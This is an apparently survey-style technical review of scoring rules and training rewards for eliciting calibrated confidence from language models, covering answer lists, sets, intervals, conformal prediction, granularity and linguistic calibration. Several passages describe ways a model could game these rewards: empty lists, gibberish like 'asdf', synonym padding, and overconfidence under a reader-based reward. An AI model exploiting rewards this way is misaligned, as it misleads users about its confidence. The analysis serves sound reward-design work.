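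The logarithmic rule needs the "none of these" slot to avoid infinite penalties. With that slot, it rewards honest probabilities for any given list, but an empty list has the highest expected score. A forecaster who names nothing puts 100% on "none of these" and always scores ln 1 = 0. Naming A at 50% gives an expected score of 0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5 = −0.693, and adding B at 20% lowers it to 0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.3 ln 0.3 = −1.030. Each new name lowers the expected score because it divides the probability that was on "none of these" between the name and the slot.

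With zeros, the expected spherical reward for naming A and B is

(0.5q(A) + 0.2q(B)) / √(q(A)² + q(B)²).

The rule elicits only the ratio of the two probabilities, so a forecaster who states 50% and 20% gets the same score as one who states 10% and 4%. If the list has only one answer, the rule is again the plain correctness reward, whatever probability the forecaster states. Adding a slot makes stating honest probabilities the best strategy again, but a forecaster can then get the maximum score by naming no answers.

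| Rule | Names nothing | Names A | Names A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier, zeros | 0 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Brier, "none of these" slot | 1 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Logarithmic, slot | 0 | −0.693 | −1.030 |
| Logarithmic, slot and 1% baseline | 0 | 1.61 | 2.20 |
| Spherical, zeros | undefined | 0.50 | 0.539 |
| Spherical, slot | 1 | 0.707 | 0.616 |

If the slot counts as an ordinary answer, the best policy under all three rules is to return an empty list. This is the same kind of confidence reward hacking as answering "asdf".

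The fourth row modifies the logarithmic rule. The scorer sets a baseline probability b for each possible answer in advance, and the reward is ln(q/b) instead of ln q. For the slot, b is the total baseline of all the unnamed answers. If the baseline is 1% per answer, a forecaster who gave only A, at 50%, scores ln 50, or about 3.9, when A is right and ln(0.5/0.99), or about −0.7, when A is wrong. With this change, naming more answers at honest probabilities never lowers the expected reward.

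The choice of baseline matters, though. If every answer has a baseline of 1%, a forecaster who names "asdf" at 0% earns about 0.003 points for correctly saying that it is less likely than the baseline. A baseline that reflects how plausible each answer is would remove this small bonus, but if the list has to be short, a forecaster may then do better to leave out the favourite. Suppose the baseline is 60% for A, the favourite, and 1% for B. A forecaster who can name only one answer expects 0.02 from A and 0.43 from B, and so does better to name B.

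### How many answers are missing?

Resin (2023), in *From Classification Accuracy to Proper Scoring Rules*, considers lists that name k of a question's m possible answers. The scorer divides the leftover probability equally among the other m − k answers and applies an ordinary symmetric, strictly proper rule to the completed forecast. Resin proves that, among lists of the same length, the k most likely answers with their honest probabilities have the best expected score, and that extending such a list never lowers its expected score.

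Under the logarithmic rule, this method is the same as using a baseline of 1/m for each answer, apart from a constant. Under the Brier rule, each unnamed answer's share shrinks towards zero as m grows, so in free text, where m is very large, the method approaches the version that assigns zero to unnamed answers.

When m is small, Resin has to exclude lists that give a named answer a lower probability than each unnamed answer receives. Suppose four answers have chances of 50%, 20%, 20% and 10%. If a forecaster names the 50% and 10% answers, the scorer divides the remaining 40% equally between the other two, which reproduces the true probabilities exactly and scores better than honestly naming the top two. In free text, each unnamed answer's share is practically zero, so the problem hardly arises.

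A longer honest list never scores worse, but a good rule shouldn't push forecasters to list every answer. Resin compares the rules on five answers with chances of 50%, 44%, 3%, 2% and 1%. Written as a reward, where higher is better, the completed Brier score is −0.688 for an honest list of one answer, −0.587 for two and −0.586 for all five. The second answer is therefore worth naming, but the other three add almost nothing. The logarithmic scores show the same pattern, at −1.386, −1.053 and −1.046.

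The two rules differ more when the list covers nearly all the probability. If the chances are 99% and 1%, a forecaster who names only the first answer loses 0.4% relative to the best possible score under the Brier rule and 25% under the logarithmic rule. The logarithmic penalty for missing the right answer also grows with the number of unnamed answers, which nobody can count in free text. In the example with A and B, naming B adds 0.59 points if there are a hundred possible answers and 2.43 if there are a million. Under the Brier rule it adds about 0.04 in both cases, so the Brier rule is more practical for lists.

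### Training a model to give three answers

Puri and colleagues extend RLCR to lists. The model reasons once, then writes exactly K different answers with a confidence for each. If cᵢ is 1 when answer i is right and 0 when it is wrong, the reward is

Σ cᵢ − (1/K) Σ (qᵢ − cᵢ)².

The model gets no reward if it repeats an answer. On questions with only one right answer, it loses the reward for correct formatting if its confidences add up to more than 1. An honest forecaster never breaks this limit, and the limit stops the model from giving 70% to both Canberra and Sydney.

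The number of right answers is a sum, but the squared error is an average, so a right answer counts for more here than in the plain Brier list. An answer with chance p and an honest confidence adds

p(1 − 1/K) + p²/K

to the expected reward. This rises with p, so the model does best to list the K likeliest answers. With K = 3, an answer with a 5% chance adds 0.034 points instead of the 0.0025 it earns under single-answer RLCR, so the model has more reason to guess on hard questions. In return, it has less reason to state its confidence accurately. Overstating one confidence by 20 points costs about 0.013, a third of the cost under single-answer RLCR.

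Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on three kinds of task. DDXPlus describes patients, and the model gets credit for naming any diagnosis on a list of plausible ones. Their version of HotpotQA has one right answer per question, but leaves out one or both of the paragraphs needed to find it. MBPP consists of short programming tasks, each with many correct solutions. The table compares the list version with single-answer RLCR, which they sampled three times to get three answers. Its "first" answer is one of these samples picked at random.

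| Task and training | Right answers in a set of three | First answer right | ECE of first answer | Tokens per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDXPlus, single answer | 0.65 | 55% | 0.02 | 1,378 |
| DDXPlus, three answers | 0.77 | 43% | 0.01 | 510 |
| HotpotQA, single answer | 0.22 | 17% | 0.13 | 1,782 |
| HotpotQA, three answers | 0.27 | 19% | 0.31 | 622 |
| MBPP, single answer | 0.89 | 27% | 0.53 | 518 |
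| MBPP, three answers | 1.38 | 48% | 0.37 | 251 |

The lists contain more right answers on all three tasks. They also take less than half as many tokens, because the model doesn't restart its reasoning for each answer. The large gain on MBPP is partly due to a weak baseline. The untrained model got its first program right 37% of the time when asked for three, so single-answer training had made the model worse.

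On DDXPlus, the accuracy of the first answer fell from 55% to 43%. Asking for three answers may explain much of the drop. A model trained on single answers with the plain correctness reward was right 50% of the time, but only 42% when the prompt asked for three diagnoses. Training it on lists left the first answer at 42%. The single-answer RLCR model dropped further, to 32%, when asked for three, so training on lists recovered some of that loss.

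It isn't clear how well the method works with longer lists. Puri and colleagues report that the number of correct diagnoses rises steadily as the list grows from two to five, but their detailed figures for the same measure fall from 0.78 to 0.62.

### Order, padding and synonyms

The reward does not depend on the order of the answers. In one DDXPlus case, a man with several chronic illnesses was coughing up blood and had chest pain and a fever. The model listed pulmonary embolism at 45%, pneumonia at 35% and tuberculosis at 20%. Nine diagnoses counted as right, including pneumonia and tuberculosis but not pulmonary embolism. The reward is 2 − (0.45² + 0.65² + 0.80²)/3, or about 1.58, whatever order the model lists them in.

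Puri and colleagues found that the model treats its first answer as the most likely anyway. Software can also sort the answers by confidence, so order matters little as long as the confidences are honest. A designer who cares about the first answer could add a small bonus for getting it right, which would reward putting the most likely answer first without changing the best confidences to report.

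The reward also gives no reason to leave a slot empty, because another guess with an honest confidence never lowers the expected reward. The prompt also demands exactly three answers, so a doctor gets three diagnoses even when the model has only one serious candidate, and has to notice that the other two have low confidences. Under the plain Brier list, a designer could subtract a fixed penalty f for every answer. Adding an answer with probability p of being correct would then raise the expected reward only if p² is greater than f, so a penalty of 0.01 would discourage answers with less than a 10% chance. The penalty doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so honest confidences would still maximize the expected reward.

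Synonyms are harder to handle. If a judge accepts both "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction", a model that is 50% sure can list both at 50% and earn 0.25 twice under the plain Brier list. The limit on the total doesn't prevent this, because the confidences add up to exactly 1. Puri and colleagues' rule against repeated answers compares text, so it would miss this pair. If the judge instead requires the exact wording of the reference answer, a model has a reason to fill its slots with different wordings of its best guess. Scoring a list therefore requires comparing answers by meaning, both to catch repeats and to judge correctness.

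A different problem appeared on HotpotQA. The model's three confidences drifted towards a total of 1, although the right answer was among the three only 27% of the time. Puri and colleagues attribute this to a strong tendency from earlier training, which the model didn't explore enough to unlearn. The reward penalizes the tendency only slightly. If the three answers have chances of 19%, 5% and 3% of being right and the model states 50%, 30% and 20%, this lowers the reward by about 0.06 points on average, while a right answer adds a full point.

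### Stating a whole distribution in one response

A model that always makes its probabilities add up to 1 could still report them honestly if its list had an entry for the answers it hasn't named. Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, ask a model to list all the possible answers, including "None of the above", with probabilities that add up to 1. They take the most probable answer as the model's final answer and its probability as the model's confidence.

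The table shows the ECE of the final answer without any training, averaged over HotpotQA questions without their paragraphs and a set of medical cases. The middle column is for prompts that ask for two guesses with a probability each but don't require the probabilities to sum to 1.

| Model | One answer | Two guesses | Whole distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.630 | 0.570 | 0.331 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.519 | 0.477 | 0.274 |
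| GPT-4.1 | 0.277 | 0.186 | 0.100 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.285 | 0.242 | 0.094 |

Accuracy differed by at most about two percentage points between stating one answer and stating a whole distribution. Stating a distribution also helped after training with an RLCR reward, where Qwen3-4B had an ECE of 0.093 with a distribution and 0.254 with a single confidence.

Both parts of the instruction improve calibration. Without "None of the above", the untrained Qwen3-4B's ECE rose from 0.331 to 0.501, and without the required total it rose to 0.435. For GPT-4.1 the increases were smaller, from 0.100 to 0.126 and 0.175 respectively. Dividing the unconstrained probabilities by their total afterwards lowered the ECE to 0.302 for Qwen3-4B and 0.125 for GPT-4.1, but the adjusted confidences were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones than those of models that made their own probabilities add up to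 the required total.

These results suggest that Puri and colleagues' lists would also benefit from a "none of these" entry. By the arithmetic above, the model should include this entry but get no credit for it, because otherwise it would score highest by naming no answers.

Wang and colleagues also found that listing alternatives can make a model less accurate and less well calibrated. On olympiad maths problems, asking the untrained Qwen3-4B for a distribution lowered its accuracy from 73.4% to 67.0% and raised its ECE from 0.239 to 0.305. They suggest that a model which works through a calculation arrives at one result and has no obvious alternatives to list. Training raised the accuracy to 74.0% and lowered the ECE to 0.205, both slightly better than the results for a trained model that stated one confidence.

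Asking for several guesses hasn't always improved calibration elsewhere either. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which asking GPT-4 for four guesses instead of one lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) on SciQ and TruthfulQA but raised it on TriviaQA. Jhang also notes that when models aren't required to make their confidences in the candidate answers sum to 1, the total often exceeds 1.

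Another way to use this excess is to ask the model about competing answers directly. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) describes DINCO, a method that has the model invent competing answers and uses its confidence in them to scale down its confidence in the original answer. It then combines the result with the agreement between repeated samples. With GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA, DINCO had an ECE of 0.089. The standard version uses five samples and five competing answers per question, so it needs several extra queries and loses the main advantage of a list, which is that it needs fewer queries.

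The best-known prompt for getting a distribution in one response comes from *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which asks a model for several responses with a probability for each, mainly to get more varied output. Jhang points out that the paper checks these probabilities against how often each answer, such as the name of a state, occurs in a body of text. A model could do very well on this check even if its probabilities were no guide to which answer is right.

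Asking for probabilities may add little even to the variety of answers. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares a version of this prompt with a plain request to list all the answers, on questions with many right answers. With up to 50 answers per question, Llama 8B covered 89.8% of the right answers when it also had to state probabilities and 88.6% when it didn't. GPT-4o covered 84.3% with probabilities and 89.8% without.

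There is much less evidence on whether the probabilities of the runners-up are accurate, although they are the reason for having a list. Wang and colleagues measure calibration only for the top answer, and their training reward follows single-answer RLCR, so it scores only that answer's confidence. A model with internal probabilities of 50% for A and 20% for B could state 5% for B and move the other 15% to "None of the above" without lowering its reward.

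Puri and colleagues score every answer on the list and report calibration for all three answers together. Compared with a correctness reward alone, also with three answers, scoring the confidences lowered the ECE from 0.10 to 0.04 on DDXPlus (diagnoses) and from 0.51 to 0.33 on MBPP (programs), but only from 0.22 to 0.21 on HotpotQA. HotpotQA is the only one of the three tasks where a question has a single right answer, so the probabilities should sum to at most 1.

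## Scoring answers that name a range, a set or a vaguer claim

An uncertain model can also give a less specific answer. In *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) asked ChatGPT several times when Mark Bils was born, and its replies included 22 March, 19 May and 15 August 1958. All three dates are wrong, but the year is right, so "1958" alone would have been correct. People often hedge like this without stating a probability, by saying "in the 1920s", "one of these two" or "a Scandinavian chemist".

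Widening a claim never makes it less likely to be true, so a score that counts only truth favours answers that can't be wrong. *Guessing as Compression* gives the example of guessing that some country will win the World Cup. A score that accepts only the exact answer is the plain correctness reward, which leads the model to guess a specific answer, such as a date. A useful score therefore has to give correct answers less credit the broader they are.

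### A fixed price for each answer

The simplest score for a set of answers gives 1 point if the set contains the right answer and subtracts a cost c for each answer in it. The expected reward is

Σ (pᵢ − c),

summed over the answers in the set. Each answer adds its own p − c whatever else the set contains, so it is best to include exactly the answers more likely than c.

The earlier forecaster gives A a 50% chance and B a 20% chance, and spreads the rest thinly over other answers. At c = 0.1, naming A scores 0.4 on average and naming both scores 0.5. Adding a third answer with a 1% chance lowers the average to 0.41. Declining to answer, by giving an empty set, scores 0, while gibberish such as "asdf" scores -0.1.

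A set with one answer earns 1 − c if the answer is right and −c if it is wrong. This is Kalai and colleagues' penalty at a threshold of c, multiplied by 1 − c, so the set score amounts to applying their penalty to each answer separately. It shows just as little about confidence as the penalty does. A scorer can fix this in the same way, by asking for a probability for each answer and averaging the score over every value of c from 0 to 1. Doubling that average gives the Brier rule for lists.

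The set score handles synonyms better than the Brier list does. A model that names both "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" incurs two penalties but can gain only one point. This works only if the judge accepts either wording.

In 1956 the psychologist Clyde Coombs and two colleagues studied multiple-choice tests on which students cross out the options they believe are wrong. With four options, a student gains 1 point for crossing out a wrong option and loses 3 for crossing out the right one. Crossing out an option with chance p of being right earns 1 − 4p on average, so a student does best on average by crossing out every option with less than a 25% chance of being right. This scoring rule is the set score with c = 0.25, multiplied by four. In 1965 Bruno de Finetti compared ways of revealing partial knowledge, including asking students for a probability for every option.

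### Intervals for dates and quantities

For numerical answers, a near miss is usually better than a wild one, and the set score ignores the difference. The usual alternative is the interval score that Robert Winkler proposed in 1972. The forecaster names an interval from a to b that should contain the truth with probability 1 − α. Written as a reward, the score is

−(b − a) − (2/α) · (distance from the truth to the interval),

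where the distance is zero if the interval contains the truth. For an 80% interval, α is 0.2, so each year of width costs 1 point and each year of a miss costs 10. Suppose a model answers "1920 to 1930". If the truth is 1925, it loses 10 points. If the truth is 1933, it loses 10 for the width and 30 for the miss, or 40 in total. The wider answer "1915 to 1935" would have lost 20 either way, and "1000 to 2000" would have lost 1,000.

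This rule encourages an honest interval. Moving the upper end one year later always adds 1 point to the penalty, but removes 10 if the truth lies beyond it, so the move is worthwhile as long as the chance of the truth lying beyond is above 10%. The best interval therefore leaves a 10% chance above it and, by the same argument, 10% below it.

In *Scoring Interval Forecasts*, Brehmer and Gneiting (2020) prove that this is essentially the only score within the standard family for such intervals that treats misses on both sides alike and stays the same when every date shifts by the same amount. It still depends on units, because measuring in days instead of years multiplies every penalty by 365. A test that mixes dates, distances and prices therefore has to rescale them before averaging.

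*LLMs are Overconfident* (2025) applies Winkler's score to language models' numerical estimates and reports that the models' intervals are too narrow. It suggests that each response draws on only part of the distribution implied by the model's knowledge, so repeating the question produces different narrow intervals.

People's intervals are usually too narrow as well, and psychologists usually attribute this to overconfidence. In a blog post, the philosophers Kevin Dorst and Matthew Mandelkern argue that people may instead be giving up some accuracy to be more informative, as they would in conversation. Winkler's score already penalizes width, so anyone who understands it has no reason to narrow the interval further. Telling a model how its interval will be scored could therefore help distinguish between the two explanations.

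### Sets that no score can elicit

A more natural instruction might be to give the shortest interval that has at least an 80% chance of containing the truth. Winkler's interval can be longer, because it leaves out 10% of the probability at each end. If something most likely happened just after 1920 and can't have happened earlier, this excludes the most likely dates.

Brehmer and Gneiting prove that no score can elicit the shortest interval for broad classes of beliefs, and so do Fissler, Frongillo and colleagues (2019) in *Forecast Evaluation of Quantiles, Prediction Intervals, and other Set-Valued Functionals*. As a simplified example, suppose a forecaster is 80% sure that something happened in 1920 and puts the other 20% on the 1950s. The shortest interval with an 80% chance is 1920 alone. If they move a millionth of their probability from 1920 to 1921, the chance of 1920 falls just below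 80% and the shortest interval becomes 1920 to 1921. A score would have to make "1920" strictly better before the change and "1920 to 1921" strictly better after it, however small the change. But an expected score is an average weighted by the probabilities, so a small enough change in them can't reverse which answer has the better expected score.

Fissler and colleagues extend this negative result to prediction regions of the smallest size. So no score always rewards a model most for giving the most specific answer it is 80% sure of, although many people would word the instruction that way. Scoring does work if it fixes the width of the range instead of the confidence level. For example, a forecaster who gets a point whenever the truth falls in the ten-year window they named does best by naming the window most likely to contain it.

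Fissler and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, scores can elicit either one member of a given kind of set or the whole set, but not both. The set score elicits every answer more likely than c, so no score for single answers can make them all equally good. Such a score would have to keep the expected scores of A and B equal as their probabilities change, which is possible only if A and B always earn the same score, even when one is right and the other is wrong.

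There is also a proven version of the set score for cases where the truth is itself a set, such as the area that a flood covers. The forecaster's score is the size of the correctly predicted area minus c times the size of the whole predicted area, so the forecaster should include every place with a chance of flooding above c. The same rule would suit questions with several right answers, with one point for each right answer and a penalty for each answer named.

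### Guaranteed coverage

Developers often care more about how often the set contains the right answer than about the penalty for an extra one. Conformal prediction lets them choose that rate, 1 − α, in advance. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the standard procedure. Each possible answer gets a score for how unusual it looks for its question, such as 1 minus the model's probability for it. The developer calculates this score for the right answers to n questions and uses the (1 − α)(1 + 1/n) quantile as a cutoff. For a new question, the set contains every answer that scores at or below the cutoff.

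With 99 questions and α = 10%, the cutoff is the 90th lowest value. If the new question is like the old ones, its right answer's value is equally likely to have any rank from 1st to 100th among all 100 values, so the set has a 90% chance of containing that answer. If the measure is 1 minus the model's probability, the set contains every answer above some probability, as does the best set under a score with a fixed penalty per answer. The conformal procedure chooses this cutoff to reach a target success rate, whereas under the set score the penalty determines the cutoff and the success rate can vary.

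Free text allows too many possible answers to check each one against the cutoff. *Conformal Language Modeling* (2023) instead samples answers until a stopping rule is met, and chooses the rule so that the set contains at least one acceptable answer with high probability. Sampling more can't help if the model never produces an acceptable answer.

Another approach removes claims instead of adding answers. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) describes how Mohri and Hashimoto split a long response into separate claims and drop the doubtful ones until the remaining text meets the chosen standard. This works for a biography, but not for an answer that is a single date, because dropping the date would leave no answer.

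Jiang and colleagues therefore make the claim vaguer. They sample 100 answers from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, group those that mean the same, and start with the largest group. They add other groups one step at a time, and at each step GPT-4o rewrites the collection as a single vaguer claim. For a question about where Pepi Litman was born, the answers go from "Kiev" to "a major cultural and historical center in central or eastern Ukraine" and then to such a center anywhere in Ukraine. They use questions with known answers to set how many samples a claim must cover to reach a target accuracy. Vaguer claims aren't always more accurate, so the researchers test each candidate threshold statistically instead of assuming that accuracy rises steadily.

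On SimpleQA and Natural Questions, accuracy on new questions stayed within the guaranteed range. On SimpleQA it was close to the lower limit, so the claims were not much vaguer than necessary. Prompting the Llama model to be less specific worked less well, because it tended to replace names with "someone" or "something". Jiang and colleagues report that their method makes a small model more accurate than GPT-4o on SimpleQA, but their marking doesn't penalise vagueness, so this doesn't show that the small model has more factual knowledge.

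The procedure adds groups by closeness in meaning rather than frequency. If the most common answer to when Brexit happened is 2020, it adds 2019 before 2016, even if 2016 is more frequent. A procedure based on a set score would add the more likely year first. "2019 or 2020" is easier to describe as one vague claim than "2016 or 2020", but it can leave out the most likely alternative.

### Why a guarantee is not an incentive

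The conformal guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that the new question and the old ones can be treated as draws from the same shuffled pool. If users start asking about more obscure people, a cutoff based on famous ones may not reach the promised coverage. The guarantee is also an average over questions, so a method with 90% coverage could be right on every easy question and only half the hard ones.

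Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee doesn't reward good probabilities, because it holds for any measure of how unusual an answer looks. A useless measure just leads to larger sets. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Language Generation with Nearest Neighbors* (2024) measures set size as well as coverage, because the largest possible set always achieves coverage.

A model trained only to reach 90% coverage could do so by returning every possible answer to nine questions out of ten and gibberish to the tenth. Conformal methods prevent this by applying the same fixed procedure to every question, so the model doesn't choose its own sets. A developer who wants the model itself to control how vague its answers are still needs a reward that penalizes broad answers.

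### Measuring the breadth of a claim

A scorer can count the answers in a list or the years in an interval, but "a Scandinavian chemist" has no obvious size. Philosophers have studied a simpler version, where everyone knows the possible answers. In *Good Guesses*, Dorst and Mandelkern (2021) imagine a student who will attend one of four law schools. The chances are 38% for Yale, 30% for Harvard, 20% for Stanford and 12% for NYU. "Yale" and "Yale or Harvard" both sound like reasonable guesses. "Not Yale" sounds odd, although it is more likely to be true than "Yale".

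They explain this by proposing that people trade accuracy against informativeness. In their formula, a false guess is worth nothing, and a true one is worth J raised to the share of possible answers it rules out. J is at least 1 and is higher the more the guesser values detail. "Yale" has a 0.38 chance of being true and rules out three of the four schools, so its expected value is 0.38 · J^0.75. The table compares their formula with the set score at several size penalties.

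| Guess | J = 2 | J = 5 | J = 12 | c = 0.15 | c = 0.25 | c = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yale | 0.64 | 1.27 | 2.45 | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Yale or Harvard | 0.96 | 1.52 | 2.36 | 0.38 | 0.18 | −0.02 |
| Yale, Harvard or Stanford | 1.05 | 1.32 | 1.64 | 0.43 | 0.13 | −0.17 |
| Any of the four | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.00 | −0.40 |

The best guess narrows from three schools to two, then to one, as the value of detail or the penalty for each extra answer increases. "Yale or Stanford" is never the best guess under either formula, because replacing Stanford with Harvard makes the guess more likely to be right without adding a school.

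Dorst and Mandelkern note that the philosopher Isaac Levi proposed what amounts to the set score in 1967, as a theory of belief. They object that it can rank a contradiction above a risky guess. If the question is whether Latif will go to Yale and the penalty for each answer is more than 0.38, "yes" has a negative expected score, while "he will and he won't" gets 0. This is a fair objection to a theory of good guesses, but in a test for language models the empty set means "I don't know", and it should score higher than a guess that isn't worth the risk. Their own formula never favours declining, because even a wild guess has a positive expected value.

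Counting the share of answers ruled out also breaks down when there are many possible answers. If Latif could attend any of 1,000 schools, "Yale" would rule out 99.9% of them and "Yale or Harvard" 99.8%. With the same 38% and 30% chances, "Yale" alone would be the better guess only if J were above about 10²⁵². Dorst and Mandelkern assume a finite number of answers and say that questions with infinitely many would need some other measure.

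### Answers at several levels of detail

Yona and colleagues avoid the need to measure breadth by preparing right answers at several levels. Their dataset, GRANOLA-EQ, has 12,452 questions. For the author of *The Adding Machine*, for example, it accepts "Elmer Rice", "an American playwright" and "a playwright". An answer that matches level i, with the most detailed level numbered 1, scores

e^(−λ(i − 1)),

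and an answer that matches none scores 0. The designer chooses λ, and a larger value makes vague answers worth less. If a model is 40% sure of a name and 90% sure of a description one level up, it should give the description when λ is below about 0.81 and the name when λ is higher.

DRAG, a method tested in the same paper, samples several answers and has a language model state what they have in common. It would turn the three wrong dates for Bils into "1958". It raised accuracy by nearly 20 percentage points on average over ordinary answers when correct answers at any level of detail counted.

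Some of these levels carry almost no information. In a manual check of 124 questions, Yona and colleagues found uninformative answers in 6% of cases, such as "a music label" for a question about which music label represents a singer. The score also treats every step between levels as equally large, although going from a day to a year loses much more information than going from a day to a month. Because wrong answers and abstentions both score 0, declining to answer never improves the score.

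Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, address these problems for dates and places. A right answer earns

log(initial range / remaining range) / log(initial range / finest range),

a wrong answer loses 1, and declining earns 0. For dates, the initial range is 1,000 years and the finest is one day. The logarithm gives equal credit each time an answer halves the range. The table applies their formula to a model that is quite sure of the year but not of the day.

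| Answer | Reward if right | Confidence needed to beat declining | Model's confidence | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Century | 0.18 | 85% | 99% | 0.17 |
| Decade | 0.36 | 74% | 97% | 0.32 |
| Year | 0.54 | 65% | 90% | 0.39 |
| Month | 0.73 | 58% | 40% | −0.31 |
| Day | 1.00 | 50% | 30% | −0.40 |

The model should answer with the year. A vaguer answer earns fewer points when right and loses just as many when wrong, so the model must be more confident in it for it to be worth giving.

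Ellinger and Groh train models on target answers rather than directly on this reward. For each fact about a famous person, they sample 20 answers, find the most detailed value that at least 16 share, and train the model to give it. If the answers have too little in common, they train it to say "I don't know". All four models they tested improved on dates. On a scale where a right day earns 100 and an error loses 100, the average score rose by about 18 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 77 for LFM2.5-1.2B. A model that mostly guesses wrong could gain a lot by always being vaguer, so they also compared training with cutting every answer to the same level of detail, whichever scored best. In several cases the trained models still did better, which suggests they had learned when to be vague.

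Ellinger and Groh measure the breadth of an answer about a place by counting how many of 1,092 cities fit it. For open-ended answers, which have no such list, they asked two people to compare pairs of answers and say which was more detailed, or whether the two were equal or impossible to compare. The two people agreed on only 68% of 200 pairs, so a reward based on such comparisons would be noisy.

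One could extend the logarithmic measure by calculating what share of plausible answers fit the claim, though the result would depend on which answers count as plausible. "A Scandinavian chemist" rules out nearly everyone alive, but if the question is who won a chemistry prize, "chemist" adds almost nothing. Even for dates, starting from a range of 100 years instead of 1,000 would lower the reward for the right year from 0.54 to 0.44 and the reward for the right century to zero.

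### Who sets the price

Better measurement can't settle how heavily to penalize breadth, because each score needs a number that doesn't come from the model's beliefs. This number is c in the set score, α in Winkler's score, J in Dorst and Mandelkern's and λ in Yona and colleagues'. Ellinger and Groh set the loss for any error equal to the reward for an exact date. Linnemann and Azhar (2024) likewise say in *Better permissible guesses* that Dorst and Mandelkern's permissible guesses depend on how one weighs accuracy against specificity.

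Psychologists have found that people make this trade-off too. Yaniv and Foster, in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, studied it by asking participants to rank estimates that differed in precision. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found that people who know little about a question often give answers too precise for their confidence, even when they are free to be vaguer. A "don't know" option lets them avoid choosing between a vague answer and a doubtful one. Models may need that option too, because an answer broad enough to be safe can be too vague to be useful.

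The right penalty for vagueness depends on how much detail the asker needs. The answer "1958" is enough to work out whether Bils could vote in 1980, but not to fill in a form that asks for a date of birth. A test can state its penalty in the question, as Kalai and colleagues propose for wrong answers, but ordinary users rarely say how much detail they need. Yaniv and Foster (1997) therefore argue that any standard for judging estimates should take into account the people who use them to make decisions.

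## Scoring what a reader can conclude from a text

How much detail an answer needs depends on what its readers will do with it, so a designer could score the readers' conclusions instead of the text. This is most useful for long answers, because nobody could list all the paragraphs a model might write about a composer, and a paragraph with a dozen claims is rarely right or wrong as a whole. But someone who reads the paragraph and is then asked where the composer was born will consider only a few cities, each with some probability. An ordinary proper scoring rule can grade those probabilities.

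The writer also no longer chooses which event is scored. If a model writes "asdf" about the composer, the reader learns nothing, so the reader's forecast puts no probability on the right city and the model gets a very low score.

### Linguistic calibration

Band, Li and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a training method in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*. They call a model linguistically calibrated for a reader if that reader makes calibrated forecasts based on the model's texts. In their example, a doctor reads a model's case note and has to choose a treatment. If the note gives condition A a 60% chance and mentions B and C, the doctor can allow for the alternatives.

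They also cite a theorem that if a reader's whole forecast is calibrated, no way of acting on the forecasts does better on average than treating the probabilities as true. The reader can also work out the average loss in advance. If only the most likely answer's probability is calibrated, both results still hold for a reader who either acts on that answer or abstains for a fixed loss.

Training starts from trivia questions with known answers, such as which classic book has a boy hiding in a ship's barrel of apples (*Treasure Island*). A separate language model rewrites each question as a request for a paragraph on the subject. The model being trained writes the paragraph, and a simulated reader uses it to assign probabilities to possible answers to the original question. The reward is the logarithm of the probability the reader assigned to the right answer.

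The model must first learn to express doubt. Band and colleagues sampled eight paragraphs per request from Llama 2 7B and had Claude 2 merge them into one, stating each claim with a confidence based on how many of the eight contained it. They trained the model on about 10,000 requests paired with merged paragraphs, then applied the reward on 40,000 more questions. Calling Claude for every reading would have cost too much, so they trained two small models to imitate its readings. One lists the answers a paragraph offers, and the other assigns each a probability.

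These probabilities need not add up to 1, so the reward includes a penalty:

ln f(y) − λ · |1 − Σ f(a)|,

where f(a) is the reader's probability for answer a, and y is the right answer. Band and colleagues prove that this is strictly proper when λ is above 1, and they use 5. Multiplying every probability by a factor Z above 1 gains ln Z, which is always less than Z − 1, and costs λ(Z − 1).

The proof allows a forecast to cover every possible answer, but a real paragraph names only a few, and the reader gives all the others 0%. (The training code replaces a zero with 0.0001 to avoid an infinite penalty.) Suppose the model gives A a 50% chance and B 20%, and has no good candidates for the remaining 30%. If the paragraph states these numbers, the expected reward is −4.93. If it states 71% and 29% instead, the expected reward rises to −3.18, because the probabilities now add up to 1. The reward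 therefore favours overconfidence whenever the paragraph leaves out plausible answers. Under the Brier rule for lists, honest probabilities stay best however many answers are missing.

In a biography of the Formula 1 designer Rory Byrne, for example, the trained model was "uncertain whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland". Byrne is South African, so a reader who takes this literally splits their belief between two wrong countries.

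### How well it worked

The table gives accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE). The first model was trained only for correct answers, the second learned from the merged paragraphs, and the third was also trained with the reader-based reward. Claude was the reader except in the second row.

| Test | Correctness only | Merged paragraphs | Reader-based reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63.3% / 0.367 | 61.0% / 0.166 | 64.7% / 0.108 |
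| TriviaQA, human readers | 59.6% / 0.404 | 57.4% / 0.163 | 60.1% / 0.116 |
| Jeopardy | 64.1% / 0.359 | 62.5% / 0.162 | 65.7% / 0.088 |
| SciQ (school science) | 56.1% / 0.439 | 54.9% / 0.313 | 56.9% / 0.213 |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 38.0% / 0.620 | 38.5% / 0.389 | 38.9% / 0.342 |
| Biographies, claim by claim | 39.9% / 0.601 | 44.5% / 0.301 | 46.8% / 0.266 |

When Claude was the reader, Band and colleagues assigned 100% confidence to every text from the first column's model, so its calibration error is just the share of wrong answers. The second and third columns are a fairer comparison, and there the reward reduced the error on every test without lowering accuracy. The result carries over well to Jeopardy questions, but the error on biomedical questions is still large, at 0.342. Band and colleagues acknowledge that some of the higher accuracy on biographies comes from vaguer claims.

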